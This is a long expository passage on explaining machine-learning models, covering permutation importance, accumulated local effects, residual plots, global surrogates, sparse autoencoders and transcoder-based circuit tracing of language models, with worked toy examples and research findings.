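An analyst who suspects an interaction can draw the individual profiles behind the average. The average represents them well if they are parallel. Otherwise, it may help to compute a separate average for each group, such as the rows with *b* = +1 and those with *b* = −1 in the small model. In the Titanic forest, the predicted chance of survival varies less with age for women than for men. When nobody knows which feature to group by, software can cluster profiles of similar shape. For 100 Titanic passengers, this produced one cluster with a steep drop before the age of 18, one with a nearly steady decline and one that was almost flat. The analyst then has to investigate separately what the passengers in each cluster have in common.

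### Impossible observations

Shuffling a column and overwriting it with one value both ignore the relations between features, so, like single ceteris paribus profiles, they can produce cases that do not exist, such as a five-room flat of 20 square metres. The model's arbitrary predictions for these cases still count towards the importance score and the partial-dependence profile.

The small model shows how much this can distort importance scores. Suppose *b* always equals *a*, so the dataset contains only the rows (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), both with an output of 14. Shuffling *a* creates the rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which never occur, and raises the expected squared error to 32. A second model that also outputs 14 for the two real rows but 1,000 for the two impossible ones fits the data equally well, yet its importance score for *a* is ½ × 986², or about 486,000. The scores differ only because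 the two models give different outputs for rows that never occur.

*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) argues against all methods that alter a column and then predict, including partial dependence. According to Zhu and Apley, the paper recommends a conditional version, which uses only plausible values, as the conditional definition of Shapley values does. But this can make important features look unimportant. When *b* always equals *a*, the only plausible value of *a* is the one already in the row, so the importance of both features is 0. Even when the correlation is 0.9, in a correct linear model with two normally distributed features, each feature's conditional importance is only 19% of its unrestricted importance, although its coefficient is the same.

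Zhu and Apley consider this underestimation as serious as the extrapolation. Which problem matters more seems to depend on the purpose. Conditional importance is close to the accuracy a team would lose by retraining without the feature, so it suits a bank that wants to stop collecting some of its data. But it is a poor guide to which inputs an existing model uses.

### Accumulated local effects

An analyst could avoid impossible flats by averaging the predictions only over flats whose area is already close to *z*. The resulting curve, called a local-dependence profile, mixes the effects of area and rooms because larger flats also have more rooms. For the model *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ with *x*₂ always equal to *x*₁, the profile for *x*₁ has a slope of 2, although the coefficient of *x*₁ is 1.

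Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals with boundaries *z*₀ < *z*₁ < … < *z*(*K*). For each observation in an interval, the analyst computes the prediction with the feature moved to the upper boundary, and subtracts the prediction with the feature moved to the lower one. The average difference is the local effect in that interval, and adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve:

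ALE(*z*) = Σ (1/*n*(*k*)) Σ [ *f*(*x* with *j* set to *z*(*k*)) − *f*(*x* with *j* set to *z*(*k*−1)) ] − *c*.

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains *z*, the inner sum runs over the *n*(*k*) observations in interval *k*, and the constant *c* centres the curve at zero.

For the loan model, one interval might cover debts from 20,000 to 22,000 euros. The calculation uses only borrowers whose debts are in this range and moves each debt by at most 2,000 euros, so the altered borrowers remain realistic. Subtracting two predictions for the same borrower also removes what income and the other features add to both. In the example *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, the *x*₂ terms cancel and the ALE curve has the correct slope of 1. The method is also fast because each observation needs only two predictions per feature. For 1,000 loans, it requires 2,000 predictions, while a partial-dependence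 profile with 21 points requires 21,000.

*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* compares the three curves for the floor area of the simulated flats. The local-dependence curve is the steepest, because it includes the effect of the number of rooms. The partial-dependence and ALE curves are parallel, which suggests that the effect of area in this model does not depend on the other features.

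The curves differ more when there is an interaction. The chapter's example is the model *f* = (*x*₁ + 1)*x*₂, where both features are uniform between −1 and 1 and always equal. The model's slope with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂. Partial dependence averages *x*₂ over the whole dataset, which gives 0, so the profile is flat. ALE averages *x*₂ only over rows where *x*₁ is close to *z*, and in those rows *x*₂ is also close to *z*. The ALE curve therefore has slope *z* at *z*. Once centred, it is *z*²/2 − 1/6, which falls until *z* = 0 and then rises.

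This U shape describes small changes to observations like those in the data, and it is easy to misread when the change is large. For an observation with *x*₂ = 1, moving *x*₁ from −1 to +1 raises the output from 0 to 2, even though the curve has the same height at both points. Each part of the curve comes from different observations, so the whole curve may not describe any of them.

ALE also reduces extrapolation without eliminating it. Wide intervals create unrealistic rows, and narrow ones contain few observations, which makes the averages noisy. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for rule-based prediction, uses 20 intervals per feature, each with about the same number of observations. Equal counts do not help if a feature has only two values. In the small model, the only possible interval runs from −1 to +1, so when *b* always equals *a*, ALE uses the same impossible rows as shuffling. Its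 curve for *a* is also flat, because the differences of +8 and −8 cancel. Apley defines a separate ALE plot for pairs of features, which can show such an interaction.

Zhu and Apley have since developed an importance measure from ALE. It accumulates local effects along many paths through the data and takes the variance of the resulting curves. In their tests, its rankings were close to those from shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and more accurate when it extrapolated badly. Tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence, because Apley also invented ALE.

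### Residual plots

To see where a model is wrong, analysts plot the residuals *y* − *f*(*x*) against the predictions or individual features, since importance scores and profiles describe the model's output but not its errors. A good model's residuals scatter around zero without a pattern. According to the study notes *Residual-Diagnostics Plots*, a pattern may mean that the model lacks a feature or includes one in the wrong form. For the simulated flats, the linear regression's residuals form two separate groups, around −200 and +400. *Apartment-prices* interprets this as a sign that the model lacks a feature with two values.

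A linear regression fitted to the small model's four rows shows the same pattern. Its best fit predicts 10 for every row, so the residuals are +4, −4, −4 and +4. A histogram of them has two separate groups, and the missing two-valued feature is the product *ab*. However, a plot of the residuals against *a* shows no trend, because each value of *a* has one +4 and one −4. The same is true for *b*. Plots against single features can therefore miss an interaction that causes all of the error.

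Plotting residuals against the observed outcome can also mislead. The page *Random Forest* shows such a plot for the flats, with positive residuals for expensive flats and negative ones for cheap flats, and concludes that the forest's predictions are biased towards the average. Forests do tend to have this bias, but the plot is poor evidence of it, because even the best possible model produces the same pattern. If two flats with identical features sell for 90 and 110, the best prediction for both is 100, which leaves residuals of −10 and +10. Plotting the residuals against the predictions avoids the problem.

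### Training data or test data?

All of these results depend on the dataset as well as the model. If *b* is +1 in three quarters of the rows, whatever the value of *a*, the partial-dependence profile of *a* in the small model rises from 8 to 12 instead of staying flat at 10, even though the formula is the same. If *a* is +1 in every row, shuffling it changes nothing, so its importance is 0. Anyone who publishes an importance score or a profile should therefore name the dataset.

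Performance figures should come from test data, since a model may have memorised the training data. Bücker and colleagues set aside 2,615 of their 10,459 credit records for this purpose. The other methods work on either set, and a feature that is important only on the training data is a sign of overfitting. Suppose the bank leaves customer numbers in its data by mistake, and a flexible model memorises which numbers belong to defaulters. Shuffling the numbers sharply raises the error on the training data but hardly changes it on the test data, where the numbers never helped.

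Profiles need a different interpretation because they are calculated without the true outcomes. If the same model has different profiles on the training and test data, the features must differ between the two sets. Biecek and Burzykowski advise investigating such differences as possible signs of data drift (a change in the distribution of the data), which also matters for monitoring after release. If a feature does not interact with others, its partial-dependence profile can only move up or down between datasets. A change in shape therefore means that the feature interacts with others in the model and that the distribution of those others differs between the two sets. With small samples, the difference may be due to chance.

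### Explaining the data themselves

Some researchers use "dataset-level explanation" to mean an explanation of the data rather than the model. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) presents several methods for describing how two datasets differ. Existing tests can detect that two datasets have different distributions, but they often return only a number, which does not help anyone decide how to respond.

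In one of their case studies, they used credit records from the same source as Bücker and colleagues' data and divided the borrowers by an external credit score. Of the 5,312 people with a score of 70 or less, 67% defaulted, compared with 26% of the 4,559 people with higher scores. The paper calls the higher-scoring group "high risk", which contradicts these counts. The researchers wanted to know why some features were more important for predicting default in one group than in the other, and which people accounted for the difference.

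They first trained many decision trees on random resamples of each group and kept those whose error was close to the lowest. For each person, they averaged the Shapley values over these trees to get a list of how much each feature mattered. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a person's group from this list. Finally, they estimated how much worse the classifier would become if each person were removed from its training data, and selected the 50 people in the higher-scoring group whose removal would worsen it most.

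Of these 50 people, about 1% of their group, 44 defaulted despite excellent credit records. On average, 99% of their credit accounts had never been overdue, their credit files were 107 months old compared with 87 for the whole group, and they had no recorded recent credit inquiries. When the researchers removed all 50 and repeated the calculation, the importance of several features, including the length of the credit history, moved closer to its level in the other group.

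The result gives the bank a specific list of cases to check for data errors or for a risk that its features do not capture. Deleting these cases just to make the datasets more alike would be a mistake, because they include defaults that the bank most needs to learn to predict. The ranking stayed almost the same when the researchers resampled the other group, but it depends on the chosen type of model and on Shapley values, so it only partly explains the data.

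Other methods in the paper compare datasets through prototypes, or typical examples. For images and sound, the researchers train a network to distinguish the two datasets, then display the examples it learned to use. They compared 928 recordings of human speech with 864 synthetic ones and found that the human speakers tended to pause before starting, while the synthetic voices began at once. A developer could fix this by adding a random delay before the synthetic speech.

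Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to evaluate such explanations and that prototypes may miss some of the differences. They tested the method on pictures of 30 kinds of office objects and 35 kinds of household objects, without giving it the objects' names. The prototypes included all 30 kinds of office objects and 34 of the 35 kinds of household objects. However, the method used 200 prototypes for each dataset. If the categories are of similar size, 200 pictures chosen at random should also include nearly all of them, so this test is only weak evidence that the method works.

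## How is a model explained as a whole?

Summaries of a dataset can miss a model's rules for rare cases, such as the loan model's rule to approve everyone who leaves the income field blank. To find such a rule, an analyst has to examine the model itself or a simpler model that imitates it.

### Models that people can read

Many banks use scorecards, which are short enough to read in full. Each range of a feature is worth a fixed number of points. An applicant might get 40 points for no missed payments, 25 for one or two, and none for more than two. The bank adds up the points for all features and refuses anyone whose total is too low. A small decision tree is just as readable, because each of its branches is a rule.

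Generalised additive models are more flexible. They have the form

*f*(*x*) = *c* + *s*₁(*x*₁) + *s*₂(*x*₂) + … + *s*(*p*)(*x*(*p*)),

where the training algorithm learns a separate curve *s* for each feature. The predicted risk can rise steeply with the first missed payment and hardly at all with the fifth. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a staircase. Because the effect of one feature never depends on another, all ceteris paribus profiles for a feature are parallel, and its partial-dependence profile has exactly the shape of its curve. The plots of the curves therefore describe the model completely.

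A readable model can expose a dangerous pattern before the model is used. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, recounts a case in which neural networks were much better than traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often, but only because hospitals treated them faster. A scorecard would show asthma lowering a patient's risk score, and any doctor would object. Some researchers cite such cases to argue that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models.

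Models quickly become unreadable as they grow. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight endpoints, but one with twenty levels can have over a million. Each tree in a random forest may be readable, but nobody can average the predictions of 500 trees in their head. An additive model with 30 features has 30 curves, and allowing every pair of features to interact adds 435 surfaces.

Readers can misread even a short formula if its features overlap. Suppose a risk score includes 60 × monthly debt payments − 4 × yearly debt payments. The second term seems to lower the score as debt rises, but yearly payments are twelve times monthly ones, so the two terms together equal +12 × monthly payments.

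### Global surrogates

When a model is too large to read, an analyst can train a readable one to imitate it. LIME does this near a single observation, while a global surrogate covers a whole dataset. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a dataset, which does not need to include the true outcomes.
2. Run the complex model *f* on every row and record its outputs.
3. Train a readable model *g* to predict these outputs.
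4. Compare *g* with *f* on new rows.

For numerical outputs, the usual measure of fidelity is

*R*² = 1 − Σ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ (*f*(*x*) − average of *f*)².

A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant prediction. For classifiers, analysts often report the share of rows on which both models choose the same label. Surrogates can also help people learn about the subject matter. Camburu cites work from 2007 that used decision trees to extract knowledge about conservation biology from trained neural networks.

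The type of surrogate matters a great deal. In the small model *f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab*, each feature has only two values, so every additive surrogate can be written as *g* = *c* + α*a* + β*b*. Its average squared error over the four rows is

(10 − *c*)² + α² + β² + 16.

This is smallest when *c* is 10 and both α and β are 0, so the best additive surrogate is the constant 10, which was also the linear regression's best fit. Its error of 16 equals the variance of the model's output, so its *R*² is 0. No scorecard, linear regression or generalised additive model without interactions can have a smaller error.

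A two-level decision tree reproduces the model exactly. It splits on the sign of *a*, then on the sign of *b*, and its leaves output 14, 6, 6 and 14. But software may fail to find this tree, because most tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time, and splitting the rows by *a* alone leaves an average of 10 on both sides. An algorithm that stops when a split brings no immediate improvement will return the constant 10 again.

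A high average fidelity can hide large local errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants leave the income field blank. The loan model approves all of them, the surrogate refuses all of them, and the two agree about everyone else. The surrogate's fidelity is 99%, although it is wrong about every applicant in this group. Analysts can look for such errors by calculating fidelity separately for each group and inspecting the rows with the largest disagreements. Neither check can reveal this error if the dataset contains no blank income fields.

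A surrogate can also match every output of a model while using different inputs. If *b* always equals *a* in the data, the surrogate 10 + 4*b* has perfect fidelity to the model 10 + 4*a*, although the model does not use *b*. The same problem occurs with the far more complex surrogates that researchers build for language models.

### Synthetic inputs and concept directions

A decision tree that tests individual pixels would mean little to a reader even if it imitated an image classifier perfectly. To understand neural networks, researchers therefore study their internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with local explanations of individual outputs. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations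 before it.

Analysts can find out what a unit responds to by creating an input that activates it as strongly as possible. This procedure, called activation maximisation, starts from random noise. The computer calculates how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. Analysts usually subtract a penalty for unnatural images from the activation, since the result may otherwise look like noise. Maximising the output for a class instead produces a picture of what the network treats as a typical dog or bicycle.

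Each run of the search finds only one such input. If the two features of the small model can take any value between −1 and +1, the search ends at (+1, +1) from some starting points and at (−1, −1) from others, and both give an output of 14. An analyst who runs it from only one starting point would miss half of the rule. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, so a single picture can give a false impression of what they do.

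In research on graph neural networks, which process structures such as molecules, "model-level explanation" often means, more narrowly, a graph pattern that an algorithm generates to trigger a particular class. This method applies activation maximisation to graphs and might, for example, produce an arrangement of atoms that makes the network predict toxicity.

Another approach starts with a human concept, such as stripes. The analyst collects images with and without stripes, records the network's activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest is called the concept activation vector. The analyst can then calculate whether a small step in this direction raises the network's output for "zebra". If it does for 90 of 100 zebra images, the network probably uses stripes to recognise zebras. A classifier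 trained on random groups of images also produces a direction, so the analyst should compare this count with the counts for random groups.

This method can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that looks for concepts without a predefined list. It collects activations from many texts, searches them for recurring patterns, labels the patterns, and estimates how much each one contributes to the output. The result can describe a whole class or a single input.

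### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for finding these patterns. It is based on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Only a few concepts are relevant to any one input, so the directions can overlap without causing too much confusion. Researchers call these directions features, although they are internal patterns and not inputs like income or debt.

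Let *x* be the list of activations at one layer. The autoencoder computes a strength *z*(*j*) for each feature, sets it to 0 if it would be negative, and tries to rebuild the activations as

*x̂* = Σ *z*(*j*) *d*(*j*) + a constant,

where *d*(*j*) is the direction of feature *j*. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*(*j*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leads to fewer of them. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that split the 2,304 activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, into 73,728 features.

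Training does not produce names for the features. To label them and test the labels, Korznikov and colleagues used a common automated procedure:

1. Find up to 15 passages of text that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Collect 50 other passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not.
4. Give the description to another copy of the language model and ask it to predict which passages activate the feature.

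The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5. A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the output. To find that out, researchers change the feature's strength and let the model continue the text. In one test, they replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

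Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show why both tests are necessary. They asked one of Anthropic's Claude models for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

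They then asked another Claude model to pick out the influential feature in ten such groups. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most, and 0.355 with information about the features' connections and the words they promote. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the passages normally used to label a feature seem to be of little help in judging its effect.

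Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'".

### From features to an explanation of one prompt

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know how its features affect each other, which a list of features does not show. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of units called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. A sparse autoencoder takes in a set of activations and reconstructs them. A transcoder takes in the MLP's input and approximates its output, so it can replace the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski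 and Nanda used transcoders to trace computations through a model in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that an improved version offered a better trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions than sparse autoencoders did.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer and all later ones. To explain a response, they run the prompt through the original model and record the active features, the attention weights and the transcoder's errors. They then add the errors back in a version of the model with transcoders and keep its attention weights fixed at the recorded values. This version gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only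 because of these corrections.

The researchers then draw a graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The link from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the strength of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection. If *s* has a strength of 3 and the weight is 0.5, *s* adds 1.5 to the input of *t*. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph is a feature attribution at every step. A full graph can have millions of links. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes it ten times smaller and lowers the share of behaviour that it explains by about 20%. People then group and label what is left.

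For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum at about 92. Together, the paths produce 95. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph predicts. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which they could not explain as neatly.

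The graph is an instance-level explanation, since it applies to one prompt, but its parts are model-level. The features and the direct connections between them are the same for every prompt, while their strengths and the attention weights vary. Reading all the connections at once, without choosing a prompt, worked well for small-number addition, where features for answers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar combinations. Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found the connections hard to understand. Two features can have a strong connection but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect on the model's behaviour.

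The method also works on other types of model. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a small Gemma model that takes both images and text, although human experts still have to derive the final explanation from the graph.

### How much of the network do these methods capture?

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two measures of fidelity. The first is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. The second is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The first measure is easier to compute, but it weights errors only by size, and a small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large error elsewhere.

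In 2025, Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%. When its transcoder replaced the smaller model's MLPs, without error corrections, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text.

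*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The best transcoder selects 360 of about 1.2 million features for each token and leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. As with surrogates, the average hides large differences, in this case between layers. In a transcoder with the same number of active features at every layer, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The best transcoder lowered the share in those middle layers by less than two percentage points.

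Zhuo and colleagues also measured how much of the influence in their graphs passes through features instead of errors. On average over 100 prompts, features supplied 90% of each node's input, with nodes weighted by importance. But only 62% of the influence from the prompt to the output avoided errors at every step, because small losses accumulate along a path. Doubling the number of features reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. If this trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features.

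Much smaller networks are easier to capture. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studies a medical model with 2.23 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Qwen3-8B. Its autoencoders explain over 99.7% of the variance in each layer and preserve about 98% of the model's top predictions. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs it studies in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and reports that the pictures remain qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but similar pictures do not prove that the internal steps are similar.

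The graphs can fail completely on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word, because attention weights are held fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for adding attention to the graphs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research.

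### Are the features real?

An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the concepts that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%.

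Differences in how often features are active explain much of this gap. Under the distribution the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of activity, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all of the rare features. Missing them matters for safety because dangerous behaviour may depend on a feature that is almost never active.

They also compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models with versions that were partly random. The best of the partly random versions kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. It scored almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder on the labelling test (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on the test with Paris and Tokyo (0.73 against 0.72).

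This comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because the directions in that version could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score on the Paris test fell to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. If a new autoencoder clearly beat the random versions, that would be better evidence that its features are real.

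A second training run may also find different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 5 million tokens of training data are enough to recover much of the performance of an autoencoder trained on 500 million. Finding features that reliably reappear across runs requires much more data. A team that stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore get features that another run would not reproduce.

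### Do the graphs show the real steps?

Transcoders can also reproduce a model's outputs without following the steps the model takes. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network by hand that checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs but used no features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Its graph shows no computation in the second layer, although the network cannot produce the answer without that layer's only unit.

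Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective of a cross-layer transcoder favours shortcuts. Once a feature is active in an early layer, it can contribute to later layers with almost no added penalty, while activating another feature there incurs one. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders for single layers showed no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true steps in GPT-2's computation. The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3 has many active features in the middle layers and very few in the last ones, so the extent of the problem may depend on the model and the training method.

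One commenter on the paper argued that the wrong steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues answered that two models can multiply any numbers correctly using different methods, and that a transcoder is meant to show which method the original model uses. Which view is right seems to depend on the purpose, since a shortcut is acceptable for predicting outputs but not for finding out whether a model really works through a problem.

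Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and try to detect it by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and its stand-in, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

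Other groups have also reproduced and extended the work. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) presents results from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. These replications make it less likely that the original findings came from programming errors or a lucky choice of examples. They are weaker evidence against the problem that Lange and colleagues describe, because transcoders trained with the same objective may all learn the same shortcuts.

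## Can explanations at different levels disagree?

Many methods, like the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, combine levels of explanation. Explanations of the same model often seem to contradict each other, for three common reasons: they answer different questions, an average hides something that individual cases show, or methods at the same level make different assumptions.

### Where the classifications draw the line

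Baniecki and colleagues add a second dimension to the division into instance and dataset levels in *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration*. Their columns show what the analyst explains, and their rows show how:

| | Data | Model | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | correlations | permutation importance, average absolute Shapley values | break-down, Shapley values, LIME |
| Profile | scatter plots | partial dependence, accumulated local effects | ceteris paribus profiles |

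A further row, for distributions, contains plots such as histograms, which show how typical a value is.

The table helps to identify explanations that differ because they are answers to different questions. In the scorecard with 3 points per missed payment, missed payments may be the most important feature across all borrowers. But for an applicant who has missed one payment, the average number, they contribute 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 to the score. Both results are correct, and they are in different columns of the table.

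*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which combines the terms of more than 50 surveys, separates local from global explanations differently. There, an explanation is local if it is valid near one input or a group of inputs, and global if it holds for all valid inputs. A partial-dependence profile for the women aboard the Titanic would therefore be local, although Baniecki and colleagues would place it in the model column. The taxonomy is not entirely consistent either, since its list of definitions ties local explanations to individual decisions.

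In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) examined eleven papers and found that many present overlapping categories as if they were exclusive. Several list "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual explanation" and "local explanation" side by side. "Simplification" describes how a method works, "feature relevance" what it produces, "visual" how it displays the result, and "local" how much it covers. LIME belongs to all four categories because it fits a simpler model, scores features, can highlight parts of an image and explains one output.

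How a method works also doesn't determine what it produces. Altering inputs can produce importance scores or a surrogate model, and an analyst can also build a surrogate from a model's internal structure. As a result, reviewers classify the same method differently. In Speith's comparison, counterfactuals are local explanations in one taxonomy and explanations by example in another. Two of the taxonomies also differ on whether integrated gradients works by perturbing inputs.

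Speith's remedy is to describe each method on several separate dimensions, many of which allow more than one label. The division into local and global also has exceptions, and some authors add a "cohort" level between them for groups. A large decision tree may be unreadable as a whole even though anyone can trace a single applicant's path through it.

The three levels used here have the same limits, and they work better as labels for results than for methods. For example, the test for whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras gives results at all three levels. The stripe direction describes the model, the effect of a small step in that direction on one picture is an instance-level result, and the count over 100 pictures is a dataset-level result.

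### From many instances to one summary

Baniecki and colleagues define several dataset-level explanations as averages of instance-level ones. Besides the partial-dependence profile, these include a common importance score, the average absolute Shapley value,

*H*(*j*) = (1/*n*) Σ |φ(*j*)|,

where the sum runs over all *n* observations. For the small model *f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab*, the Shapley values of *a* are:

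| *a* | *b* | Output | Shapley value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 14 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 6 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 14 | +2 |

The mean of their absolute values is 2, which shows that *a* has an influence even though its partial-dependence profile is flat. Their ordinary mean is 0, but it is useless as a measure of importance, because with independent features it is 0 for every feature of every model.

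The absolute mean also loses information, because it is 2 for *a* in both *f* and the model *k*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 2*a* + 2*b*, even though *k* has no interaction. An analyst can tell the models apart by comparing the score with the profile, which is flat for *f* but rises from 8 to 12 for *k*. Permutation importance also separates them, since shuffling *a* produces an expected squared error of 32 for *f* and 8 for *k* if each model's outputs are the true labels.

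Plotting the individual Shapley values against the feature avoids averaging. For the small model, the plot has points at both +2 and −2 for the same value of *a*, so the effect of *a* must depend on something else. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) made such plots practical for models built from decision trees, with an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values fast enough to cover a whole dataset. The paper's summaries show the overall structure of a model while keeping the explanation of each observation. Analysts can also cluster attributions to look for faults.

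### Explanations for groups

An intermediate option is to give one explanation to each group of similar cases. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build a tree of explanations. Its leaves explain single observations, its root explains the entire dataset, and the branches between them explain groups. To build the tree, the computer minimises

Σ (LIME's loss for observation *i*) + β Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × ‖θ(*i*) − θ(*j*)‖.

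Here θ(*i*) is the list of LIME coefficients for observation *i*, and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the strength of the link between observations *i* and *j*. When β is 0, each observation has its own ordinary LIME explanation. Increasing β penalizes differences between the coefficients of linked observations more heavily, so their explanations merge until only one remains. Users who know that some observations belong together can strengthen the links between them.

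The small model shows how the levels of such a tree can differ. With the weights from the earlier LIME example, the leaf for (+1, +1) has a coefficient of 4 for each feature and the leaf for (−1, −1) has −4 for each, but a single explanation for all four rows has coefficients of 0. In their tests on public datasets, Ramamurthy and colleagues linked observations with neighbouring predictions. In the small model, this rule would link the two rows with an output of 14, although their explanations are opposites, and merging them would give 0 for both features.

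In one test, the researchers explained a neural network's predictions of pump failures at 2,500 oil wells. At the level with four groups, an expert recognised two groups that contained mostly the same type of pump from different manufacturers. The pumps in one group came from two manufacturers known for better pumps. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the expert helped the researchers choose the level and interpreted the groups afterwards.

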